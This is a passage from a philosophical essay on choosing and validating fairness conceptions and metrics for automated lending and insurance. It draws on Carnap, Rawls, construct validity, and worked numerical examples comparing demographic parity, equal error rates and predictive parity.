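It also counts against few conceptions that anyone defends. Equal approval rates might build trust among people whom banks have long turned away. Equal error rates might reassure applicants who know they would repay, and predictive parity might help loan officers trust the scores. Supporters of each metric could accept the statement and still disagree. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do not use it to choose a conception when they discuss lending. They follow an earlier paper by Buijsman that adopts Rawls's account, and they concede that the earlier paper relies on Rawls's influence and does not use the concept's function to defend the choice.

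The unjust town is a harder case for the statement of what fairness is for. For two hundred years, people there dealt with one another according to the idea that a fair loan suits the borrower's station. The town was peaceful, and most labourers trusted their lenders. This conception did very well if judged only by harmony and trust, while a reformer who told labourers that they deserved the merchants' terms would have reduced both, at least for a while.

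Buijsman and Veluwenkamp can reply that they are describing a normative function, and that people have no good reason to want harmony that depends on keeping labourers in their place. That seems right, but then the judgement about good reasons, rather than the phrase "harmony and trust", rules out the town's conception. The assessor should therefore write that judgement into the statement. For example, the assessor could replace "trust" with "trust that the lender deserves", but would then have to explain what a lender must do to deserve it.

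A narrower statement might read: "In lending, the concept of fairness gives applicants grounds to challenge a lender's decisions, and gives the lender a way to answer those challenges, so that applicants do not have to depend on the lender's goodwill." This distinguishes fairness from politeness, since a polite refusal gives an applicant no grounds for challenging it. It also counts against a conception that looks only at the lender's reputation. It does not rule out any of the three metrics, but they can now be compared by which complaints each would let an applicant make.

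The narrower statement also counts against the town's conception, but not firmly. Labourers could challenge a lender who treated one of them worse than another, but if they asked why merchants paid less, the lender could answer that merchants have a higher station. To exclude this answer, the assessor could add that a lender's reasons must not appeal to rank. Many people would welcome the addition, but the town's lenders would reject it, so the assessor would have to defend it as a claim about what lenders owe borrowers.

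## Judging whether a conception serves the purpose

Several conceptions of fairness can fit the same stated purpose. For example, applicants could challenge a lender by pointing to unequal approval rates, unequal error rates, or approvals that mean different things for women and men. The assessor needs criteria for comparing these conceptions, and then a way to check that the metric matches the one chosen.

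### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap's criteria for explication are a good place to begin because they require the least agreement about values. One of his standard examples was the everyday concept of a fish, which he took to include whales. It suits fishmongers, but biologists needed something else, so they replaced it with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, works out what the four criteria require:

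- **Similarity.** People must be able to use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter. Carnap allowed considerable differences, even about clear cases such as whales.
- **Exactness.** Carnap wanted the new concept to be less vague than the old one. Brun requires only that it be no vaguer, because *piscis* would be an improvement even if its boundaries were just as blurred.
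- **Fruitfulness.** People should be able to state many general truths with the new concept, such as scientific laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** The definition should be simple, and so should the laws that mention the concept. Carnap used this mainly to choose between concepts that did about equally well on the other criteria.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant, while the other three criteria make it worth switching to.

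Brun recommends writing down the purpose and the conditions of success before introducing the new concept, which makes it harder to adjust the conditions to suit a favourite definition. In one of his examples, mineralogists who use the Mohs scale count one mineral as harder than another if it leaves a visible scratch on it. They need a definition that covers all minerals, is easy to use and ranks diamond above most other minerals. The scratch test meets these conditions, although some minerals resist scratching better in one direction than in another. Brun thinks the advantages outweigh this flaw, but he holds that there are no exact rules for weighing one criterion against another, and that we can't in general expect a single best definition.

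Carnap's criteria do little to separate the three fairness metrics. All three have exact definitions that fit on a line or two. They are also fruitful in Carnap's sense, because researchers could use them to prove that equal error rates and predictive parity conflict when base rates differ, which nobody could have proved about "fair" in its everyday sense. Similarity is more promising, but people disagree about which everyday judgements a new concept of fairness must preserve. Brun thinks the answer depends on what people will use the new concept for, which is why a fishmonger and a biologist can disagree about whether whales are fish without either being wrong. So the assessor cannot apply even the similarity criterion without a statement of purpose.

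### When precision and consistency mislead

Queloz's example of a sharper concept of a person that permits infanticide shows how much depends on the purpose. He has in mind proposals such as Michael Tooley's, which offered a precise concept of a person as a basis for more systematic ethics. A follower of Carnap could reply that such a concept fails the similarity criterion because it gets clear cases wrong, but Carnap accepted *piscis*, which excludes whales even though the older concept of fish included them. The two cases differ in how people use the concepts. Whales lose no protection when biologists stop calling them fish, whereas people rely on the concept of a person to decide whom it is wrong to kill. Counting the cases on which an old and a new concept agree would not reveal this difference.

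Queloz does not object to precision where people already want it. The philosopher Kevin Scharp thinks the ordinary concept of truth leads to paradoxes and has proposed replacing it with two new concepts wherever avoiding paradox is the main concern. Queloz allows that people may have good reason to use them there. But he objects to Scharp's later, more general view that philosophers should model their theories on systems of measurement, even for something like justice. This objection is relevant to fairness metrics because a quantity can be exact, consistent and easy to compute without being what borrowers need from an idea of fair lending.

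The dispute between Dworkin and Williams over liberty and equality is about consistency between concepts. Dworkin regarded "integrity among our concepts" as a value in itself, so for him there was always a reason to prefer definitions that do not conflict. He accepted that political choices involve losses. A country that shows equal concern for all its citizens might produce fewer great poems than one that favours its poets, but that loss would not wrong anyone. Dworkin was worried about conflicts in which a government does something wrong whatever it chooses.

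In *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, Queloz explains that Williams doubted we could or should eliminate the conflict between liberty and equality. A new definition would not change what people care about. Queloz adds that Dworkin's definition would make the concept worse, because people who adopted it would no longer notice a real conflict between two things they want. Winter (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, similarly argues that putting coherence first risks neglecting what we care about in these values.

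Williams's side seems stronger to the extent that the losers in a political decision have a real grievance, but Dworkin's distinction between a cost and a wrong still helps an assessor. Suppose a bank adopts predictive parity and, as a result, refuses good payers more often in one group than in another. Little is lost by a definition on which the applicants have no complaint about fairness if these refusals are only a cost, but that definition hides a wrong if they are one. Consistency does not settle which they are, because either answer allows a consistent definition.

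The assessor should therefore explain a conflict between two requirements before trying to remove it. One of the requirements may be a mistake, but sometimes people have good reason to want both, and the concept should reflect that. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Queloz argues that vague and even conflicting concepts are sometimes what we need, and tries to distinguish helpful clarification from "conceptual gerrymandering". A bank that redefined "fair" to exclude an awkward complaint would be a plausible example of gerrymandering.

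### The functional criterion

Köhler and Veluwenkamp judge versions of a concept mainly by its most important normative function, which is the effect that gives people the strongest reason to have the concept. They separate the decision to have a concept at all from the choice of a version. A good function is a reason to have a concept, but it may not be enough if the concept is objectionable in a way that no revision could fix.

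In the comparison with a kitchen knife, a designer can trade some sharpness for safety but can't use toxic materials, however good the blade. The best design also depends on the user. A cook needs a very sharp knife to fillet fish, while a child is better off with a blunter one.

For concepts, the resulting criterion is that the best conception in a given setting meets three conditions:

1. It breaks no moral constraint.
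2. It serves the most important function well.
3. It has more in its favour than its rivals do, once the assessor has also weighed lesser functions and costs.

Suppose the main function of fairness in lending is to give applicants grounds to challenge a lender's decisions. On one conception, a lender is fair if it applies the same cut-off to everybody. An applicant who knows her score can check this, but she cannot use this conception to object that the score underrates people like her. On a rival conception, a lender is fair if it approves the same share of applicants who would repay in every group. She can use this conception to make her objection, but only if somebody publishes the figures, since she cannot see other people's files. Which conception serves the function better depends partly on what the lender discloses. The assessor could read past complaints and ask which of them each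 conception would have helped applicants to make.

A moral constraint might rule out a conception that did well on this test. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a lender that wanted to compare approval rates by sexual orientation would have to collect data that would endanger its applicants. Köhler and Veluwenkamp also mention Nicholas Smyth's view that people have reason, whatever the consequences, not to revise concepts that form part of someone's identity, such as those of gender and race. Few people's identity depends on the concept of a fair lender, but an assessor who sorts applicants by gender or race has to define those groups, and Smyth's view would apply to those definitions.

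Lesser functions might include helping staff find mistakes and letting a regulator compare banks. Köhler and Veluwenkamp add that engineers should consider at the design stage whether people will be able to use the concept at all.

The criterion works only as well as the assessor can weigh different kinds of reasons, such as moral and practical ones. Köhler and Veluwenkamp assume that people can compare such reasons, and acknowledge that this is controversial. They think that if two functions are equally important, engineers should aim at both, either with two versions of the concept or with one that serves both equally well.

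An assessor can discard any conception that does worse than another on some consideration and better on none, even without deciding how much each consideration matters. Choosing among the remaining conceptions takes judgement, and the assessor should say which consideration decided the choice.

### What a concept lets people do

A conception can serve its purpose and also have less welcome uses. Marchiori therefore proposes that conceptual engineers also examine a concept's affordances, meaning the actions, uses and thoughts that it makes possible or hinders for a particular user in a particular context. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and designers later adopted it. Designers make chairs for sitting, but people can also stand on them to reach a shelf or use them to prop open a door.

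Affordances differ in strength and change with the user and the setting. The concept of a disorder leads people in a clinic to think about diagnosis and treatment, but in everyday life it may lead them to think of deviance and to shun the person with the disorder.

Marchiori suggests that affordances can be a reason to choose one concept over another when the two are otherwise equally adequate. For example, "fake news" and "disinformation" both capture the spread of false information. But "fake news" may encourage distrust and help people discredit their opponents, whereas "disinformation" may direct attention to who is to blame and how institutions should respond.

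Definitions of fairness can be compared in the same way. Predictive parity concerns only the people whom a bank approves. The bank could turn away half of the women it now approves, chosen at random, and the share of approved women who repay would stay about the same. If fairness is defined as equal approval rates, a bank could close a gap by lending to people who are likely to default. The definitions are not intended for these uses, but a bank under pressure to report good figures might discover both.

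Marchiori does not want affordances to replace functions, because a concept has so many possible uses that a list of them would give engineers no clear standard. That seems right, but affordances should sometimes count as more than a tie-breaker. If a definition made it easy to shut a group out of credit, that would be a reason to reject it, even if it served its main function slightly better than its rivals. This could already count as a drawback under Köhler and Veluwenkamp's criterion, but Marchiori adds a prompt to look for such uses before anyone adopts the definition.

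The remarks about "fake news" are an illustration, not an experimental finding. A bank could test its own case by giving two groups of loan officers different definitions of fairness and asking each group to meet its definition as cheaply as possible. The changes each group chose would show what its definition makes easy.

### When to split a concept

Sometimes no single conception works well because people use one word for two purposes. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of responsibility for harm done by self-driving cars. Someone can cause a crash without deserving blame, while someone who had no direct part in operating the car can deserve blame for it. Investigators need causal responsibility to predict failures and moral responsibility to decide whom to praise or blame, so it makes sense to assess the two conceptions separately.

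However, people can always invent another distinction. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine dividing justice into "a-justice", for decision-making processes whose names begin with a to m, and "b-justice", for those whose names begin with n to z. Nobody would learn anything from separate figures for the two.

One proposal is that splitting a concept in two is worthwhile when the split follows a regularity in the world. If it does, describing the two things separately should be no more complicated than describing them together. For example, the same animals have hearts and kidneys, but the two organs do different work. A joint description would have to cover both organs, so it would be no shorter than two separate ones. By contrast, splitting justice by letter adds a rule about spelling and captures nothing that "justice" left out.

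The length of a description depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so this is a rule of thumb. An assessor can also ask whether an organisation could improve in one respect while getting worse in the other, and whether the two failures would need different remedies.

Distributive fairness concerns who receives benefits and harms, and procedural fairness concerns how people make the decisions. A hiring process can be fair in one sense but not the other. A lottery spreads the chance of a job evenly but ignores merit, so it calls for a better selection procedure. A firm that judges each applicant carefully on merit might still hire hardly anyone from a district with poor schools, and the district would then need better schools or training.

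Even the split between procedural and outcome fairness is open to dispute. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that, on Rawls's theory, judging whether a procedure is just requires considering its outcomes. If outcomes alone determined whether a procedure was just, a separate measure of procedural fairness would be unnecessary. Because Rawls's account is controversial, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend keeping the two apart for now. An assessor in doubt also has a practical reason to do so, since readers can combine two figures later but cannot recover them from a single combined figure.

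Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that accuracy might serve as a metric for procedural fairness in hiring. The firm would check whether the people it selects go on to do the job well. A hiring lottery would do badly on this metric because it picks good and bad workers alike. But accuracy captures only part of the conception. A firm could select very accurately and still refuse to let candidates see or correct their records, which many people would call unfair.

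### Checking that the metric fits the conception

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts social scientists' methods to judge computer systems. It calls different conceptions of fairness "theoretical understandings" and metrics "operationalizations".

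The first test is reliability, because a measure that varies for no reason is a poor guide. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A bank could test its fairness metric in a similar way by comparing results from two periods in which neither its rules nor its applicants had changed much.

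Jacobs and Wallach then distinguish seven aspects of validity, each a matter of degree. Face validity means that the figures look plausible. Plausible figures are weak evidence in a measure's favour, but an absurd figure is a good reason to investigate. Content validity means that the metric includes everything relevant to the conception and nothing else, and combines it in the right way. Some American healthcare systems estimated how much care patients needed from the cost of their care. This measure had poor content validity because cost also depends on access to care, so patients who had struggled to get treatment appeared to need less of it.

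The same case also illustrates discriminant and predictive validity. A metric has weak discriminant validity if it picks up something it was not supposed to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients whom one such model selected for extra help were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. The model was partly measuring access to care. A metric has predictive validity if it predicts relevant facts that were not used to construct it. The model did badly here too, because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy.

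Convergent validity means that a metric agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. For example, the low effectiveness score given to Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, conflicted with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably match other scores that treat arrests as a record of crimes, but that would not show that either measures crime well.

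Hypothesis validity means that the figures support claims researchers have good reason to believe about the construct. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the figures. For example, a designer could measure someone's standing height perfectly and choose a kitchen counter to match, but the counter would be useless if the person used a wheelchair.

Suppose the bank's conception is that good payers should have the same chance of a loan in every group, and its metric is the gap in their approval rates. The assessor could run several checks:

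- **Content.** The bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If it estimates this from the records of approved customers, the assessor should ask how the two sets of people differ.
- **Convergence.** Experienced loan officers could reread a sample of rejected files without knowing the applicants' group, to see whether they find a similar gap.
- **Discrimination between constructs.** The gap might mostly reflect how much data the bank holds on each group, and not how it treats good payers.
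- **Prediction.** If applicants in each group are equally ready to appeal, a group with a lower approval rate among good payers should win more appeals.
- **Known hypotheses.** The gap should shrink after the bank drops a rule that wrongly excluded good payers in one group, such as a rule that treats maternity leave as unemployment.
- **Consequences.** The assessor should watch how staff behave once the gap becomes a target.

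These tests presuppose a conception, so they cannot show which conception is right. COMPAS was fair when judged by predictive parity and unfair when judged by equal error rates, but this is not evidence that either metric is invalid, because Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two measure different conceptions of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach want people to treat the dispute openly as one about values, because the mathematics makes it less accessible to the people the system affects.

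Whether consequences belong in this list is also debatable. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating consequences as part of validity, and they add that a measure shapes how people understand what it measures. But a harmful consequence does not always mean that the metric measures the wrong thing. Staff may be misusing a sound figure, in which case the bank should keep the metric and change how staff use it. It is safer to record harm and poor measurement as separate findings.

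*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these tests to language models that researchers use to judge other systems' output. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies construct validity to evaluations of AI agents that run in several automated stages, and models how failures compound from one stage to the next. Failures can compound in a fairness audit too. If a bank guesses applicants' ethnicity from their names and uses a second model to estimate who would have repaid, errors in either step can distort the reported gap. Jacobs and Wallach had already warned that inferring characteristics such as ethnicity is likely to cause harm even when people do it carefully.

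*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) is more directly about choosing a conception. It argues that researchers have concentrated on building metrics without first spelling out what unfairness means in the setting, which leaves the metrics ambiguous and less valid.

Many developers seem to skip this step too. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that several teams inferred fairness from general measures of performance, such as accuracy or the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and the true positive rate. Others had no fairness metric. General measures describe how well a system performs across everyone, so a lender's system could score very well while refusing most of the people in a small group who would have repaid their loans.

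### A checklist of evidence

| Criterion | Evidence the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Clear cases of fair and unfair lending that the parties accept, written down before anyone drafts a definition |
| Exactness and consistency | Trial cases that two people classify separately, and a check that the requirements can hold together |
| Fruitfulness and simplicity | Examples of what staff can explain or predict with the conception, and a test of whether they can apply it unaided |
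| Main function | Complaints, interviews or a trial showing that the conception has the intended effect, and an argument that people have reason to want that effect |
| Moral constraints | A list of the data and conduct that the conception requires, and of the people whom these could harm |
| Lesser functions and costs | Reports from others who rely on the concept, such as regulators and loan officers |
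| Affordances | A trial in which staff try to satisfy the definition as cheaply as they can |
| Splitting | A realistic case in which one part improves while the other gets worse |
| Fit between metric and conception | Repeated measurements, independent reviews of files, outcomes that nobody used to build the metric, and records of how staff respond to it |

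## Two worked cases: lending and insurance

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp illustrate their two steps, from concept to conception and from conception to metric, with a bank that makes loans and an insurer that sets premiums. They start from John Rawls's theory of justice in the lending case and from two ideas of solidarity in the insurance case. Working through both cases with invented figures makes it easier to see how much the choice of metric depends on the conception and how much it depends on facts about who is harmed.

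### Rawls's two principles

Rawls's first principle is that everyone has the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech. His second is that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. This last requirement is called the difference principle.

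Basic liberties take priority over the other principles, and fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that an automated system can therefore be fair by some statistical measure and still be unjust. For example, a lender that marks applicants down for their political posts or the company they keep violates their freedom of speech and association, no matter which rates it equalises between women and men.

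Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires more than the metric that computer scientists call "equal opportunity", which requires only equal true positive rates. Under Rawls's principle, a person's social class should not affect their chances when competing for a position. Achieving this may take better schools or subsidised tutoring as well as impartial selection.

Rawls's difference principle judges policies by how well off the worst-off are, not by how far they are behind. Suppose one policy leaves the poorest group with 10 units of income and the richest with 20, while another leaves them with 12 and 40. The difference principle favours the second policy, although the gap is wider. Most fairness metrics compare groups with each other, so deriving any of them from the difference principle requires some argument.

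### From Rawls to equal false positive rates

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, offers such an argument. For lending, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A loan is an economic benefit and not a position in society, so the difference principle governs it.
2. The bank should therefore choose the policy that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible.
3. The outcome that affects borrowers' welfare most is a false positive, which here means a loan that the bank grants and the borrower does not repay.
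4. The bank should therefore concentrate on false positives, and the metric to track is whether false positive rates are equal across groups.

The same reasoning leads to different metrics in other settings. In the diagnosis of lung cancer, Buijsman expects a missed case to do more harm than a false alarm, provided doctors run further tests before starting treatment, so the metric would be equal false negative rates. In hiring and education, fair equality of opportunity takes priority, and the natural question is whether an applicant's social class had any causal effect on the decision. Researchers seldom have a causal model good enough to answer this, so Buijsman suggests demographic parity as a simpler substitute, on the assumption that talent is equally common in every group.

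The first step is doubtful for some loans. A student loan pays for a degree, and a business loan may determine whether someone can work for themselves. If fair equality of opportunity applies to these loans, demographic parity is easier to justify than equal false positive rates. Buijsman accepts that philosophers still dispute how far equality of opportunity extends, and leaves it partly to organisations to decide which of their decisions it covers. A bank would have to decide which of its products it covers before applying Rawls, and might use one metric for student loans and another for car loans.

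Some philosophers doubt that Rawls's principles apply to a bank's decisions. Rawls wrote them for the "basic structure" of society, the way its major institutions distribute rights, duties and the advantages of cooperation. *Fairness as Equal Concession* (van Nood and Yeomans, 2021) therefore concludes that his theory does not apply directly to decisions by AI systems. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) similarly objects that researchers who borrow these principles have not based their concerns on principles meant for individual actions.

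Buijsman replies that companies are part of society and do a lot to shape it, so a society cannot live up to the principles if only its government follows them. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) similarly treats automated decision-making as a microcosm of social institutions.

This reply is more convincing for the credit market as a whole than for one bank. Who can borrow, and on what terms, affects people's life prospects, so the rules of the credit market are plausibly part of the basic structure. But those rules could be just without every firm aiming at the welfare of the worst-off, and a bank that alone gave up profit to help them might lose its business to competitors. Rawls therefore gives a regulator a clearer reason to act than he gives the bank's managers.

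The fourth step also has a gap. The difference principle requires the bank to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, but it does not require the rates of two groups to match. If both groups have a false positive rate of 20 per cent and the bank lowers it to 5 per cent in the poorer group only, the rates become unequal, yet the poorer group may gain. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp grant that Rawls is not concerned with making the rates perfectly equal, but they think equalising them will very likely also maximise the worst-off group's welfare. If it does not, they say, one can maximise that group's financial position directly.

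On this reading, equal false positive rates matter only as an indicator of welfare. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equality of false positive rates does not track anything about fairness. The conflict with that view is softened because an indicator can be useful without being part of what it indicates. But it has to be reliable, and an assessor who finds it misleading about the group's welfare has no reason to keep it.

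### What the lending simulations found

The evidence about harm to borrowers comes mostly from simulations. The best known is in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, where Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) simulated what happens to borrowers after a lending decision. At the time, most research on fairness metrics covered only the moment of decision. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850, and data on how often people with each score had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

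They then compared three lending policies. In the first, the bank maximised its profit with no fairness constraint. In the second, it maximised profit subject to demographic parity, and in the third, subject to equal true positive rates. They measured the average change in the scores of Black and white borrowers.

Demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank met its target by lending to many people who were likely to default. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and demographic parity did not lower the group's average score. The other two policies did not lower it in either setting.

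The borrower's break-even point explains the pattern. If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, the expected change in their score is

75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. A bank that loses four units on a default and earns one on a repaid loan makes money only if p is above 4/5. A bank that maximises profit will therefore turn away applicants between 2/3 and 4/5, although a loan would raise their scores on average. Demographic parity can bring these people in. But if the bank still needs more approvals to reach the target, it will go on to applicants below 2/3, whom the loans will harm on average.

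Liu and colleagues also proved more generally that demographic parity and equal true positive rates can each help or harm the disadvantaged group, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups, so neither is always better. Requiring equal true positive rates can even lead a bank to lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. But if the bank underestimates how many people in the group can repay, it was already lending too little, and both constraints are less likely to do harm.

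The study gives less support to equal false positive rates than it may seem to. Liu and colleagues did not test that metric, although Buijsman and Veluwenkamp present it as the way to avoid the harm the study found. The study also cannot show, as they say it does, that defaults are by far the most harmful outcome, because its model assumed that a default lowers a credit score by 150 points and a repaid loan raises it by 75. A credit score is also only a rough guide to how well someone's life is going.

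Data on real applications can leave the same question open. Buijsman discusses a study in which Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a mortgage model to be less biased against Black applicants. It approved 12,494 of them, compared with 4,722 under the original model, but the average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. Buijsman cannot say whether Black applicants gained, because the study did not report how many of them would have ended up in debt. If a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the extra loans would help on balance only if fewer than one in three ended in default.

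In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo used this kind of model to ask whether a fairer policy could also turn out better for the lender once borrowers' scores had changed. In their main simulations, a default still lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, but a refusal lowered it by 50, and repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150. In all three settings, a lender that gave fairness little or no weight could have chosen a fairer policy that was better for one side and no worse for the other. The smallest weight on fairness that avoided this problem lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 620, 580 and 550 respectively. This happens because lending to applicants just below the old cut-off costs the lender little, and those who repay come back as safer customers.

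Valdrighi and colleagues call the fairness measure in these simulations "Rawlsian", but they use the word differently from Buijsman. They aim to minimise the highest rejection rate of any group, so a loan that ruins the borrower counts as a success. They recognise this danger, and in one test they assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. Giving more weight to fairness then made Black applicants less likely to be able to repay in future. A lender that judged itself by its accuracy would still have seen its results improve, because borrowers who defaulted became worse risks, whom it could then "correctly" refuse.

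### A bank with two groups of applicants

An invented case shows how the choice of metric depends on the harm a default does. A bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 would repay. The bank approves 560 of the group A applicants, of whom 480 repay and 80 default. In group B, which is worse off, 400 would repay. The bank keeps its policy for group A and looks for a policy for group B that satisfies one of the three metrics.

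Equal error rates require the bank to approve 80 per cent of good payers and 20 per cent of would-be defaulters in group B, as it does in group A. Demographic parity requires it to approve 56 per cent of group B. Predictive parity requires that six of every seven people it approves repay. Suppose a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1 and a default harms the borrower by c, and assume for now that a refusal has no effect.

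| Policy for group B | Approved | Repay | Default | Good payers refused | Group B's total | Total if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 560 | 350 | 210 | 50 | 350 − 210c | −70 |
| Equal error rates | 440 | 320 | 120 | 80 | 320 − 120c | 80 |
| Predictive parity | 210 | 180 | 30 | 220 | 180 − 30c | 120 |

The last column uses the ratio that Liu and colleagues assumed, in which a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. At that ratio, demographic parity leaves group B worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing. Predictive parity does best, although it gives false positive rates of 5 per cent in group B and 20 per cent in group A. So an assessor who accepts both the difference principle and this ratio should not recommend equal false positive rates for this bank.

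The answer depends on c. Moving from predictive parity to equal error rates adds 230 borrowers, of whom 140 repay and 90 default. This helps group B only if 140 is greater than 90c, which means c is below about 1.56. Moving on to demographic parity adds another 120 borrowers, of whom 30 repay and 90 default, which helps only if c is below 1/3. Demographic parity is therefore best for group B when c is below 1/3, equal error rates are best between 1/3 and about 1.56, and predictive parity is best above that. If c is greater than 6, group B would be better off with no loans than under any of the three.

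Three assessors could therefore agree on Rawls's conception and on every count in the table, and still recommend three different metrics. The value of c might be 0.25 if the loans are small and the lender writes off bad debts without pursuing anyone, or 5 if a default means losing one's home. An assessor applying the conception has to know how a default affects people in group B, and can learn this only from evidence. The bank could collect some by comparing the later finances of applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-off.

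The recommendation also depends on the assumption that a refusal changes nothing. Suppose instead that a good payer whom the bank turns away goes to a more expensive lender and ends up worse off than before by an amount r. The bank refuses 220 such people under predictive parity and 80 under equal error rates. With c still at 2, group B's totals become 120 − 220r and 80 − 80r, respectively. Equal error rates are better for the group once r is above about 0.29, so a fairly small harm from wrongful refusals is enough to reverse the recommendation.

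Adding up gains and losses within group B is a choice. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) observes that a method which protects the group with the worst average is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. At c = 2, the gains of the 180 people in group B who repay under predictive parity offset the losses of the 30 who default, but those 30 still lose 2 each. If the assessor applied the difference principle to individuals, the worst-off person would be a borrower who defaults, and the bank could protect that person only by making no loans that might go wrong. Few people would want such a bank, so it seems more reasonable to judge a policy by the group's prospects, provided that the assessor also reports how many of its members the policy harms.

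Buijsman makes an exception for policies that would bankrupt the bank, since that would not help the worst-off in the long run. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it makes 160 on group A. With equal error rates, it loses 160 on group B and breaks even. Overall, it would earn 220 under predictive parity and lose 330 under demographic parity. But these totals cover only one round of lending. Valdrighi and colleagues found that borrowers who repay may be more profitable customers the next time, so the totals can make a generous policy look more expensive than it is.

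If the group's welfare is what counts, the bank could also pursue it directly, without using a fairness metric. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could maximise the average improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. If c is 2 and the bank can afford it, this would mean lending to everyone in group B whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. None of the three metrics is designed to produce that cut-off.

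Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give two reasons for keeping statistical metrics anyway. Developers know how to train a system to satisfy these metrics, but training one to improve people's finances is harder. Statistical metrics also separate the system's own effect from other influences on those finances. These are good reasons to use such metrics when building a system. In an impact assessment, however, the bank could first report its best estimate of the effect on group B, then give the false positive rates as supporting evidence.

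### Two kinds of solidarity in insurance

An insurer doesn't usually decide whom to accept so much as how much each person pays. A traditional standard for this is actuarial fairness, which requires each person's premium to match the risk they bring to the pool. If Dᵢ is the premium that person i pays and Yᵢ is the total of that person's claims in a year, actuarial fairness requires

Dᵢ = E(Yᵢ)

where E(Yᵢ) is the amount the person can be expected to claim. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, argue that nobody can check whether an insurer meets this standard, because nobody can observe an individual's risk. An insurer sees only whether the person had an accident, which is partly luck. It can estimate the risk from the records of similar people, but there is more than one way of being similar. For example, a 22-year-old who drives only in the countryside belongs both to a group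 with many accidents, young drivers, and to a group that may have few.

Baumann and Loi therefore turn to fairness between groups and the purpose of insurance. People buy insurance to avoid bearing the cost of a misfortune alone. Chance solidarity means that people who face similar risks share the costs when one of them is unlucky. Under risk solidarity, people at low risk also subsidise people at high risk. Income solidarity subsidises people with little money. All insurance involves chance solidarity, which needs no moral motive. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also explains, it emerges whenever people dislike risk enough and an insurer can pool their risks.

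For private insurance with chance solidarity, Baumann and Loi recommend sufficiency, the family of metrics to which predictive parity belongs. People who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whichever group they are in:

E(Y | D = d, G = a) = E(Y | D = d, G = b)

An insurer can check this because the average claims of a large group are close to its expected claims. If women and men who pay 600 a year claim different amounts on average, the premiums are biased against the group that claims less.

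Baumann and Loi reject the other two families of metrics. Demographic parity would require the same average premium in each group, even if one group has more accidents. Separation would require the same average premium in each group among people who turned out to have the same claims. But two drivers who had a year without accidents may have run very different risks.

### One premium or two

Suppose an insurer covers two groups of equal size. Each member of the high-risk group has a 10 per cent chance of making a claim of 10,000 in a year, and each member of the low-risk group has a 4 per cent chance. The expected claims per member are therefore 1,000 and 400. Ignoring overheads, the insurer can cover its costs either by charging everyone 700 or by charging each high-risk member 1,000 and each low-risk member 400.

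| | One premium | Two premiums |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group pays | 700 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk group pays | 700 | 400 |
| Subsidy to each high-risk member | 300 | 0 |
| Kind of solidarity | Chance and risk | Chance only |
| Demographic parity | Satisfied | Violated by 600 |
| Sufficiency | Violated: the same 700 goes with expected claims of 1,000 and 400 | Satisfied |

Under both arrangements, nobody who has an accident has to find 10,000 on their own, because those who were luckier have paid for it. Both therefore serve the purpose of insurance, so that purpose does not determine which is fair. The disagreement is about which misfortunes people should share. With two premiums, they share the cost of accidents, and with one premium they also share the cost of being likely to have an accident.

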